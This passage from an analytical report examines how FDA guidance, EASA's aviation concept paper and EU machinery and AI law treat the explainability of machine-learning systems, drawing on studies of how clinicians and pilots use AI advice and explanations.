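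The FDA also relaxed what developers have to disclose. In 2022 it asked for a summary of the software's logic or methods. It now asks for a summary of the "general approach", with as much detail as suits the user, and warns against overloading clinicians with information. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this change for companies with complex algorithms or trade secrets, but question whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety in the revision as a whole.

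Neither version excludes a model merely because it is opaque. The FDA lists machine learning among the methods a developer might summarise, and expects a plain-language account however complex or secret the software is. In one of its examples, a developer trained a program on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The program fails the fourth criterion because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about the mix of patients and the independence of the test data, and does not show which variables most influenced each recommendation.

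A developer could apparently fix all three without making the model's calculations traceable. Software can list the influential variables for almost any model, but the list may be the kind of after-the-fact rationalisation that Sheh and Monteath warned about.

### Two invented products

Suppose one company sells a program that helps family doctors choose drugs for high blood pressure, and another sells an alarm that uses a neural network to warn hospital staff when a patient is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within six hours.

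| Criterion | Blood pressure program | Sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Passes: uses laboratory results and single readings from clinic visits | Fails: uses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings, which form a pattern |
| 2. Medical information | Passes: uses the patient's record and a published guideline | Fails: the hourly readings do not count as medical information |
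| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Passes: gives the doctor a ranked list of drugs | Fails: raises an alarm about one condition |
| 4. Independent review | Passes: shows the guideline, the facts that match it and any missing data | Fails: staff must act too quickly to review the basis |

A program that recommends blood pressure drugs might rank an ACE inhibitor first for a 34-year-old woman. ACE inhibitors can harm a fetus, and her record does not mention pregnancy. The program displays "pregnancy status: not recorded" next to the treatment guideline's warning, so the doctor asks her before prescribing. The doctor can catch the problem because the guideline and the patient provide information independent of the program.

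Under the FDA's criteria, a short deadline can count against a product more than an opaque model does. If the sepsis company dropped the hourly readings and used only laboratory results, its product would still be a device. The FDA gives sepsis alerts as an example of software that fails the third and fourth criteria. Listing the variables behind each alarm would not help, because staff would have no time to study them. But if the company used the same kind of network to estimate a patient's risk of kidney failure over the next five years, and disclosed its data, test results and main variables, the product might well escape regulation.

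### Testing a device on its users

A different FDA document, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), would apply to the sepsis alarm's manufacturer. The manufacturer first lists the tasks that users perform and identifies the critical ones, meaning those that could cause serious harm if someone did them wrongly or not at all. It judges tasks by how severe the harm could be rather than by how likely a use error is, because that likelihood is very hard to estimate before a product is on sale. Responding to an alarm would be a critical task, and changing the screen's brightness probably would not.

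The manufacturer then tries to remove the hazards. The FDA prefers design changes, then protective features, and regards instructions and training as the weakest remedy. The manufacturer runs the human factors validation, which covers the critical tasks, only after this step.

The test customarily includes at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. If nurses receive the sepsis alarm and doctors act on it, the manufacturer needs at least 15 of each, and they should not be its own employees. Participants get the same training as real users, then wait long enough to forget some of it before the test. The testers record errors, near misses and difficulties without helping, and afterwards ask participants what they were thinking. Some tasks require only knowledge, such as knowing which patients the device is unsuitable for, and the testers check these with questions.

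Suppose two of the 15 nurses press "acknowledge" and assume that this has paged a doctor, when it has only silenced the alarm. The manufacturer has to work out why each nurse made the mistake, how badly a patient could suffer and whether a different design would prevent it. The button could page the doctor automatically, for example, and the manufacturer would then test the revised version. Reporting a success rate of 13 out of 15 would not be enough, and a test with 15 people is too small to show that an error is rare.

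As with the Patriot, the test also has to include cases where the software is wrong, both false alarms and patients whose sepsis it misses.

The FDA has dealt with AI mainly by asking for more information about it. In June 2024 it published non-binding transparency principles for machine-learning devices jointly with the Canadian and British regulators. The principles call for clear information about a device's intended use, development, performance and limitations, and about its logic when available. They also cover who needs this information, when and in what form. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which includes a sample "model card" (a short standard summary of a model) and suggests evaluating whether users can understand and apply what they learn about the AI.

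That guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a priority for the coming year, according to the trade journalist Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that the agency has withdrawn its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The withdrawal came on 7 January 2026, but the decision-support guidance reissued three weeks later still refers developers to the withdrawn document.

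### Whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of AI explanations for clinicians. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 states diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions and chest X-rays. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a standard model and others from deliberately biased ones. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

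Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points with explanations. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 points with explanations. These explanations, which were heat maps, should have revealed the bias by highlighting areas largely irrelevant to the disease, but they recovered only about two points of the loss, which could easily be due to chance. The result is compatible with a benefit of up to about seven points, so heat maps may still be of some use, but they did not come close to making a biased model safe. Jabbour said in Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that there was "still a lot to be done" to develop better explanation tools.

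*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) reports an experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The AI's suggestions changed what they prescribed, but adding a list of the factors behind each suggestion had no further effect. Doctors who called the explanations useful were no more likely to be influenced by them.

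*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) tested 19 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin and an experimenter acting as the nurse. Some of the AI's recommendations were unsafe. The doctors looked longer at these than at the safe ones, so they apparently sensed a problem, but they did not turn to the explanations to resolve it. Their ratings of an explanation's usefulness again did not match how much attention they paid to it. The study is small, but its results fit the illusion of explanatory depth and are a reason to distrust a developer who offers user satisfaction as evidence for the fourth criterion.

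Research published in 2026 mostly confirmed that wrong AI advice does harm, but the evidence that explanations reduce that harm is weaker. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that incorrect advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies, while the effects of explanations were less consistent. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with AI predictions. It was 88.5 per cent when heat maps were added, but this further gain was not statistically significant. In another, 97 clinicians rated heat maps as understandable and trustworthy, but the study did not test whether the clinicians made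 better decisions with them.

Expertise only partly protects people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent. As in the experiment with unmanned vehicles, the advice was wrong far more often than users would tolerate in practice.

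Some newer figures overstate how far AI misleads people. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), doctors could see the AI's suggestions in 140 consultations. The AI was wrong in 51 of these, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched its mistake in 29 of the 51 (57 per cent). But when the AI ran in the background, where doctors could not see it, they still made the same mistake as the AI in 19 of 47 cases (40 per cent). Much of the agreement therefore came from cases that were hard for both, and the difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

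In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians reached the right diagnosis 62.5 per cent of the time when the tool was right and 40 per cent when it was wrong. The wrong advice may have misled them, or the children whom the tool misjudged may also have been harder for people to diagnose. The study cannot separate these explanations because it compares only right and wrong advice.

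Clinicians do not accept every AI recommendation. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study from October 2026 in which most participants were nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they trusted them less on average than correct ones. The paper contrasts this result with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied more on correct than incorrect advice and mostly trusted their own judgement. Specialists looking at skin images can compare the AI's answer with what they see, while a nurse reading a short case description may have little to compare it with.

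Most of the experiments on explanations used heat maps or lists of factors, which give some information about the model but add no evidence about the patient. The blood pressure program shows the doctor a guideline that somebody else wrote. In the fourth criterion, Congress trusts the clinician to check the software's recommendation. That trust is more reasonable for this kind of program than for a neural network with a list of influential variables, but the FDA's guidance allows for both.

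A developer could test whether clinicians use an AI's explanations by giving them false ones. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) did this in ten cases by shuffling the reasons for an AI's recommended insulin dose without telling the doctors. If doctors are as confident with shuffled reasons as with real ones, the reasons are not helping them check the dose.

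### Accuracy instead of explanation

Some philosophers and doctors conclude that regulators should ask for proof of accuracy and stop asking for explanations. The philosopher Alex John London made this case in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still unclear why lithium stabilises mood. They used both drugs because experience and trials showed that the drugs helped. Plausible theories have also led doctors to adopt treatments that later proved useless or harmful. London therefore thought that requiring explanations could deprive patients of more accurate tools. He wanted developers to validate each system for a specific task and doctors to use it only for that task.

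Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) that current explanation methods cannot reassure a doctor about an individual decision. A heat map may highlight part of a lung, but it does not show which feature there influenced the model's output, so doctors tend to assume it was the one they would have looked for. They thought explanations could still help developers find faults, but recommended thorough testing on patients from several places as the main safeguard.

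The case against relying on clinicians to check software grows stronger as the software improves. Suppose a program gives wrong advice in 50 of 1,000 cases, and clinicians who check it reject half of the wrong advice, which prevents 25 errors. If they also reject a tenth of the 950 correct recommendations and choose something worse, they add 95 errors, and the total rises from 50 to 120. With a program that is wrong in 300 cases, the same clinicians would prevent 150 errors and add 70, so the total would fall from 300 to 220. Checking therefore helps with a poor program but can do harm with a good one, unless clinicians are much better than those in this example at telling good advice from bad.

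The comparison with drugs is weak because aspirin works in much the same way in every hospital, but software can perform very differently when patients, equipment or record-keeping change. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals were using. At the University of Michigan's hospital, it missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis, while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. Its developer had reported much better performance. The evidence of accuracy that came with the product did not reveal this problem, though an explanation might not have either. London's argument therefore depends on testing software in each new setting and continuing to monitor it.

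In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should build models that people can follow directly, rather than try to explain opaque ones. She reasoned that an explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the model could replace it. She also rejected the choice between accuracy and explanation, having found that models people can follow are often as accurate as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful variables, such as age or laboratory results. She helped develop a score for predicting seizures in hospital patients, in which a doctor adds up points for six features, mostly from a recording of the brain's electrical activity. A doctor who disagrees with the result can see which points produced it.

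Caruana and colleagues (2015) found that their model of pneumonia risk rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. These patients had in fact died less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, some of them could have died. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the model, and they could remove the faulty rule. An accuracy test on the same hospitals' records would not have exposed the rule, because it would have raised the model's score.

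In that case the developers found the mistake before any clinician used the model. Readable models are less certain to help the people who have to act on their advice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had members of the public estimate apartment prices using a model. People who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because the extra detail distracted them. Doctors know far more about patients than the participants knew about apartments, so the result may not apply to them. Interpretable models are also harder to build for X-rays and scans, because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor.

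These positions conflict less than they seem to, because different people need to understand different things. Developers and hospitals have good reason to want a readable model, because it lets them find faults like the asthma rule. Clinicians need to know which patients the software has not been tested on, and they need an independent way to check its advice. If clinicians have neither the time nor the means to check, evidence of accuracy in their own hospital protects patients better than an explanation does.

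### Generative AI and who is responsible

The FDA now faces the same choice with generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. The paper proposes ranking risk by how strongly the software directs the user, up to acting on its own, and by the harm a wrong output could cause. The FDA did not explain which of these products count as devices (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). It also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for close monitoring afterwards, which would make evidence from real use more important.

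In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. A chatbot that cites guidelines and lists several treatments might meet all four criteria and so go unregulated. Its fluent prose could also worsen automation bias, although *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but untested.

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that organisations representing hospitals and doctors have asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, because developers are best placed to evaluate them. Their request covers software that the FDA regulates. For software that is exempt from regulation under the fourth criterion, the law still depends on the clinician to find mistakes.

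## European aviation guidance on explainable machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and aviation equipment in the EU. In March 2024 it published Issue 2 of a concept paper on machine learning. The paper divides explainability into numbered objectives for applicants, the companies seeking approval. An applicant would have to work out which of a system's outputs need an explanation, how detailed each explanation should be and when to give it.

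EASA wrote the paper to show applicants what it is likely to expect, and calls the objectives usable but not definitive. The paper is not a rule, but its objectives can still affect a project because EASA can draw on them when it sets special conditions for a novel design.

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a machine-learning application produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. It distinguishes operational explainability, which is for end users such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers, from development and post-operational explainability, which is for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators.

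### Levels of AI and the explanation each one needs

EASA classifies systems by how the operator and the AI divide authority, which it defines as the ability to make decisions without the other's approval. It expects operators to need more explanation as the AI takes on more of the work, until no operator remains.

| Level | What the AI does | Operator's authority | EASA's example | Explanation the operator needs |
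|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Improved display of nearby traffic | Nothing beyond existing rules |
| 1B | Supports a decision | Full | Assistant that proposes where to divert | Enough to use the AI's output in deciding |
| 2A | Acts under the operator's direction | Full | Assistant that configures the aircraft for landing | Enough to work with the AI without excessive mental effort |
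| 2B | Makes and carries out some decisions under supervision | Partial | Virtual co-pilot for a single pilot | Enough to negotiate with the AI over a shared goal |
| 3A | Decides and acts alone unless the operator overrides it | Limited, after an alert | Several drones supervised by one person | Enough to decide whether to override |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None | Fully autonomous flight | None |

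A system is classified at the highest level it can reach, even if the crew often use it in a simpler mode. If in doubt, the applicant should assume the higher level. A program that picks out a radio frequency from a controller's speech and suggests it to the pilot is Level 1B, because the pilot validates the frequency before anyone tunes the radio.

EASA adds nothing at Level 1A because it considers that such a system does not change how the operator works, so existing rules on flight-deck design, such as the European version of section 25.1302, are enough. But the levels measure authority rather than the harm a mistake could do, and EASA accepts that a 1A system can be safety-critical. The lamp that misled the crew at Three Mile Island had no authority, and a machine-learning system that estimated the valve's position and lit the same lamp would be Level 1A. Flight-deck rules would require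 the lamp to be clear and predictable, but they were not written for an instrument whose reliability depends on how closely current conditions resemble its training data.

### Whether Level 3B really needs no explanation

EASA sees no need for end-user explanations at Level 3B because systems at that level, by definition, have no end user. It still expects explanations for developers and investigators at every level from 1 to 3.

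The conclusion is weaker if it means that nobody needs an explanation while the system is running. EASA's other example of Level 3B is fully autonomous control of a sector of airspace. Nobody would supervise that system, but pilots in the sector would receive its instructions. If it told a crew to turn towards a thunderstorm, they would have to decide whether to comply, and a reason such as "traffic on your left" would help them. Similarly, a human controller handling a self-flying aircraft would need to know what it was about to do.

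Applicants must list the end users who are meant to interact with a system. Few systems will reach Level 3B if that list includes everyone who must respond to the system. But if it includes only supervisors, a system can reach Level 3B even when pilots have to respond to it without understanding it. A better rule would require an explanation for anyone who has to act on the AI's output, whatever their authority over the AI.

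The American rules for self-reliant nuclear plants are more cautious because they still require people who can shut the reactor down. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of a shutdown, so evidence that the system works matters more when there is no pilot.

### The objectives for the person using the system

Objectives EXP-10 to EXP-16 cover what the operator learns, in what form and when. EASA's example of a diversion assistant illustrates them. If a passenger falls ill, the assistant might recommend an airport, a route and a fuel figure.

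Under EXP-10, the applicant works out the need for explanation separately for each output that matters to the operator's task. The operator probably needs reasons for the choice of airport, but may need to know only what wind the software assumed for the fuel figure.

EXP-11 calls for explanations in a clear and unambiguous form. EASA takes this to mean that operators perceive the explanation correctly, understand it in the context of their task and can act on it. A crew might perceive the message "B preferred: medical" correctly but not understand it, if they cannot tell whether "medical" refers to a hospital near the airport or a doctor at the terminal.

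EXP-12 concerns relevance, and it sets the most useful test of the group: the recipient must be able to use the explanation to judge whether the decision is appropriate. EASA suggests what it might contain:

- the AI's goal
- the assumptions and context behind its training
- its usual reasoning, or the weight it gave each factor
- the circumstances it took into account
- any trade-off between operational needs, cost and risk
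- the sources of its data

The last of these could matter most to the crew. If the assistant shows that its weather report is 50 minutes old, and a controller has just told the crew about fog, they have grounds to reject the recommendation. As in the experiments on transparency displays, the explanation helps because the crew have separate information to compare it with. The heat maps that Jabbour and colleagues showed to clinicians would be hard to check in this way.

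Under EXP-13, the applicant sets the level of detail according to the task, the situation, and the operator's expertise and general trust in the system. A novice may need the reasoning spelled out, while an expert may not. EXP-14 lets operators adjust the detail where the system has that feature. The designer can set a default, operators can choose their own setting beforehand, or the system can adapt to circumstances within limits fixed in the design. Adjustable detail can lead two pilots in the same cockpit to different conclusions, for example if only one of them has seen the age of the weather report.

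Trust is a poor guide to how much detail an explanation should give. EASA reasons that people who trust a system may accept a shorter explanation, while people who distrust it may ask for more. This is a plausible description of behaviour, but a system designed around it would give the least information to the people most likely to accept a wrong answer, such as the Patriot crews who had learned to trust their system. Another of EASA's objectives requires that the system create no risk of over-reliance, and an applicant could satisfy both objectives only by setting the level of detail according to how reliable the system is in the current conditions. EASA also points out that an explanation can properly lower trust, for example by warning of a malfunction.

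Under EXP-15, the crew should know beforehand about any action that will affect how they fly the aircraft. EASA's example is a system that can lower the undercarriage, which changes the aircraft's performance and could startle a crew not expecting it. Information with long-term consequences can come while the system is acting. When there is no time to read, the explanation can come afterwards. Under EXP-16, operators should also be able to ask for an explanation or for more detail.

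EASA also describes an experimental Boeing taxiing system that shows how explanations might be timed at Level 2A. The software processes the ground controller's spoken clearance, plans a route across the airport and displays it. The aircraft does not move until the crew approve the route, and they can take over at any point. The crew therefore receive most of the explanation while the aircraft is standing still, when a mistake is easy to correct.

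### Latent explainability and the cost of detail

Operators can get some of the explanation in training, long before they use the system. They learn how it works, which later lets them explain its behaviour to themselves. EASA calls this knowledge latent explainability.

A pilot who knows that a diversion assistant ignores runway repairs will check for them without an on-screen prompt. The pilot has acquired a mental model of the system in advance, which the Lion Air crews lacked for MCAS.

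Instructors can seldom explain how a machine-learning model works in a way that lets pilots predict its output, so training has to concentrate on the model's behaviour and limits. It should also let pilots practise handling wrong outputs. EASA asks organisations to adapt their training and to assess whether the AI will erode their staff's skills, but gives no syllabus for teaching the limits of a particular model.

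Issue 2 covers only models that do not keep learning after EASA approves them. What pilots have learned about a model therefore stays valid between approved updates. However, an update could make that knowledge wrong without changing the display. If a new version of the diversion assistant began to account for runway repairs but stopped using reports from other aircraft, a pilot trained on the old version would check for repairs instead of checking those reports.

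Latent explainability matters because explanations given during flight take up attention. According to EASA, a detailed explanation may produce the best understanding but takes mental effort, while a terse one may leave the operator confused. As a rough illustration, a 60-word explanation takes 15 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. In that time, an aircraft flying at 90 knots down a normal three-degree approach travels about 700 metres and descends about 36 metres. Reading the same 60 words in a briefing before the flight would take no attention during the approach.

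EASA leaves the applicant to balance what operators learn in training with what the display shows. Training can cover general facts about the system, so the display needs to show only information specific to the moment, such as the age of a weather report. This works if the operator remembers the training, which is harder to check in flight than whether a message appeared on the screen.

### Explanations for engineers and investigators

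Developers, certifiers and investigators need far more technical detail than a pilot and usually have time to study it. EASA covers explanations for these groups in objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09. The applicant identifies who needs explanations and why. The explanations should at least help establish how inputs lead to outputs, find remaining bias in the model and show that it has no unintended behaviour.

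Some methods explain the model as a whole, for example by finding the images that most strongly activate part of a network. Others explain a single output, such as the saliency map, a type of heat map. An engineer can run a saliency map on thousands of pictures and discover that a runway detector relies on a hangar next to the runway. A pilot could make little use of the same map during a landing. The medical evidence is consistent with such explanations being more useful to engineers than to operators.

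Several of the objectives for engineers produce information that later reaches the operator. The applicant should build in an estimate of the system's confidence in each output, and monitors that check whether inputs, outputs and confidence stay within specified limits. The limits on inputs come from the operational design domain, a formal description of the conditions the model is built for, such as a range of brightness. Under objectives EXP-18 and EXP-19, operator training must include procedures for responding to the monitors, and the system must warn the operator of unsafe conditions in time to correct them.

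EXP-09 covers data recording. The recorded data should let airlines monitor how crews use the system, let the manufacturer detect when operating conditions drift from those it assumed, and let investigators reconstruct an accident. For an airborne system, investigators need a crash-resistant memory that records the AI's inputs and outputs and how the crew interacted with it, possibly including voice recordings or images of the crew's actions. An explanation computed after a crash can prevent another crew from meeting the same fault.

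EASA accepts that it may be impossible to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective, and in that case the applicant should consider an extra layer of protection against the remaining risk. EASA also will not initially accept machine-learning components that need software assurance level A or B, the levels for software whose errors could do the most harm. These measures reduce the harm a wrong output can do even if neither the pilot nor the engineer understands why it was wrong.

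### A landing aid that reads the runway

An annex to the concept paper applies the guidance to a landing aid that the company Daedalean developed for light aircraft. A camera on the nose films the view ahead. A neural network locates the four corners of the runway in the image, and conventional software uses them to calculate the aircraft's position. The display shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the desired approach path, sideways and vertically, as radio-based landing systems do. Daedalean's system uses the camera as its only external sensor and works only by day, in good visibility and with hard-surfaced runways.

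EASA classifies the system as Level 1A because it gives the pilot information without suggesting any action. This is debatable, because the annex says the system can also signal that the pilot should abandon a landing, which looks like decision support and therefore Level 1B. Connecting the system to an autopilot would raise it to Level 2 or higher. EASA also assumes that the system could contribute to failures up to "hazardous", the class just below catastrophic.

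The annex covers three objectives for the pilot. To meet the clarity objective, the prototype display shows an enlarged picture of the runway with the detected corners marked. To show that the explanation is valid (EXP-17), Daedalean relies on the system's estimates of its own uncertainty. To meet the objective on unsafe conditions, the system switches off its guidance when the picture differs too much from its training data or the uncertainty is too high.

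The annex does not apply the objectives on need, relevance, detail, customisation, timing and requests. An applicant might meet them, and show that it had, along these lines:

| Stage | What the pilot learns | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flight | The system needs daylight, clear air and a hard runway; its guidance depends on the marked corners; what to do if the guidance disappears | Pilots shown unfamiliar runways and weather predict whether the guidance will work |
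| During the approach | Which runway the system is tracking, where it has placed the corners and how far the aircraft is off the path | Pilots notice when testers have moved the corners or selected the wrong runway, and do so high enough to recover |
| After landing, on request | When the guidance switched off, and which monitor switched it off | Pilots can tell a passing cloud shadow from a fault that a mechanic should see |

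The marked corners are a good explanation because the guidance is calculated from them. If a mark sits on the grass, the guidance is wrong, and the pilot can see why. In Sheh and Monteath's terms, the display shows a step in the real process, not a rationalisation. It also puts the evidence next to the claim, so the pilot can compare the marks with the picture of the runway. The picture has to be enlarged because a runway 30 metres wide, seen from three kilometres away, spans about half a degree, roughly the apparent width of the full moon.

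An approach can be unsafe even when the corners are marked correctly. The system could mark the corners of a parallel runway perfectly, so the display also has to identify which runway the system is tracking. The pilot could also have set the wrong approach angle, and the marks would still look right all the way down. A test that only moved the corners would miss both errors.

Switching off the guidance means the pilot doesn't have to interpret an uncertainty figure at a busy moment. This is safe in clear daylight, when the pilot can continue by looking out of the window, but it depends on the monitor detecting every image that the network handles badly. Pilots who have learned that unreliable guidance is switched off may assume that any guidance they see is correct. A monitor failure would then be more dangerous than if they had never known about the monitor. Testers should therefore include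 approaches on which the guidance is wrong and the monitor fails to switch it off.

The uncertainty estimates need a separate check. A range that is meant to contain the true position 95 per cent of the time should do so on runways that were not in the training data. The number of pictures is a misleading measure of how much testing was done, because a camera taking ten pictures a second during a two-minute approach produces 1,200 pictures of one runway in one kind of light.

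A fairly small trial with pilots could expose a bad display. If 29 pilots each flew one approach with misplaced corners and all of them noticed the error, the applicant could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one pilot in ten would miss it. That result would be far too weak to justify much credit for operator action in a system that can contribute to a hazardous failure, so most of the safety would have to come from the network, the monitor and the limits on where pilots may use them.

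### Objectives without methods or thresholds

EASA does not explain how applicants can show that they meet EXP-10 to EXP-16. It does not say how to measure whether an explanation is clear, how many operators must understand it, how quickly they must do so, or how many wrong outputs they must catch. One company could ask three of its own pilots for their opinion and another could run a hundred simulator sessions with deliberate errors, and both could claim to have met EXP-12. For the engineers' objectives, EASA names some methods, such as saliency maps, but only as illustrations, and they mainly suit networks that analyse images.

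EASA writes that explainability must be made operational before anyone can measure or assess it. It offers five attributes as a start, which are understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity, and expects research and industry standards to supply more. It asks applicants for quantifiable bounds on how well a model will perform with data it has not seen, but not for comparable bounds on how well the operator will perform with the explanation.

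There are fair reasons to leave the numbers out. The same objectives cover cockpits, control towers, maintenance hangars and airports, and a time limit that suits a mechanic would be too long for a pilot on approach. A fixed list of explanation methods would soon be out of date. Section 25.1302 also works without numerical thresholds.

These are reasons not to set one threshold for everybody, but each project could still have its own. EASA could require applicants to state in advance which wrong outputs the operator should catch, within how many seconds and how often, and then to test representative operators on them. The FDA's customary minimum number of test users shows that a regulator can do this without dictating the design. Without a similar requirement, how demanding the objectives are will depend on which official reviews the project.

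### From concept paper to rules

EASA has begun to turn the concept paper into regulation. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains draft specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA's terms of reference for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base it on Issue 2 of the concept paper. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the public had three months to comment.

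According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone-training site, the draft covers Levels 1 and 2 and puts operational explainability in a specification on human-centred design. It excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit this general framework into the existing rules for each part of aviation. The second proposal was not among the recent publications that EASA (2026) listed for a conference of aviation authorities that September.

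The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions, as quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. It also wants humans to remain the sole decision-makers, which would rule out Level 2B as well as Level 3. EASA is more permissive and allows extra protection to make up for what nobody can explain. The disagreement matters most for deep neural networks. Read literally, the association's standard might exclude the landing aid because nobody can follow its network step by step, even though a pilot can check the corners it finds.

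On 3 June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3 applications and to more kinds of AI, including reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. EASA (2026) explains that the end user of a Level 3 application may be somewhere else or not present at all. A new Level 0 covers AI that gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with an end user.

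The draft also bears on whether Level 3B needs explanations. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on its opening chapters, describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, a separate automated system monitors the AI in place of a person. The automated overseer needs information about the AI's state and limits rather than an explanation in words, and people must decide in advance what it should treat as a mistake. It must also fail independently of the AI it monitors, since two networks trained on the same images may both fail to detect the same obstacle.

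In its September paper, EASA tells authorities more explicitly than before that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests they ask applicants whether the human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations. Boeing's assumptions about 737 MAX pilots would have failed that test.

EASA has applied its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, without waiting for the rules. Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first applications might appear within 12 months in runway overrun warning systems, followed by traffic detection.

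Neither product is likely to be a demanding test of the operational objectives. EASA gives a better traffic display as an example of Level 1A, for which it asks for no new explanation. A crew who hear an overrun warning have seconds to act, and EASA sees no benefit in explaining anything to them at that moment. They will have to learn the warning's limits in training. The diversion assistant and the virtual co-pilot, which would have to give reasons that a pilot can challenge, come later.

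## European Union law on machinery and artificial intelligence

EASA's guidance covers only aviation, but two European Union laws apply similar requirements across many industries. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers most machines with powered moving parts, from chainsaws to factory robots. One clause calls for self-learning machines to communicate to their operators what they are about to do and why. The AI Act of 2024 requires companies to make "high-risk" AI systems understandable to the people who oversee them.

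As of December 2026, neither requirement is binding. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and until then manufacturers follow a 2006 directive that has no such clause. The AI Act's main high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to late 2027 and 2028. Under the same law, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery.

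### The clause on planned actions

Point (g) of section 1.1.6, "Ergonomics", in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation applies "where relevant" to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. Manufacturers must adapt such a machine to respond to people appropriately, for instance through words or gestures. Operators must also receive understandable information from the machine about its planned actions, for example "what it is going to do and why".

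The clause mentions reasons only as an example of what a machine might communicate. It is one of seven ergonomic principles that manufacturers must take into account, and its stated purpose is to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress, not to prevent accidents. If the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet a requirement in the annex, the manufacturer need only come as close as possible.

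The Machinery Regulation defines "operator" more broadly than most of the rules in earlier sections, to include anyone who installs, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. A message that only a trained technician understands may therefore not be enough. A worker who only walks past is an "exposed person". The machine must respond appropriately to that worker but does not have to indicate its planned actions to them.

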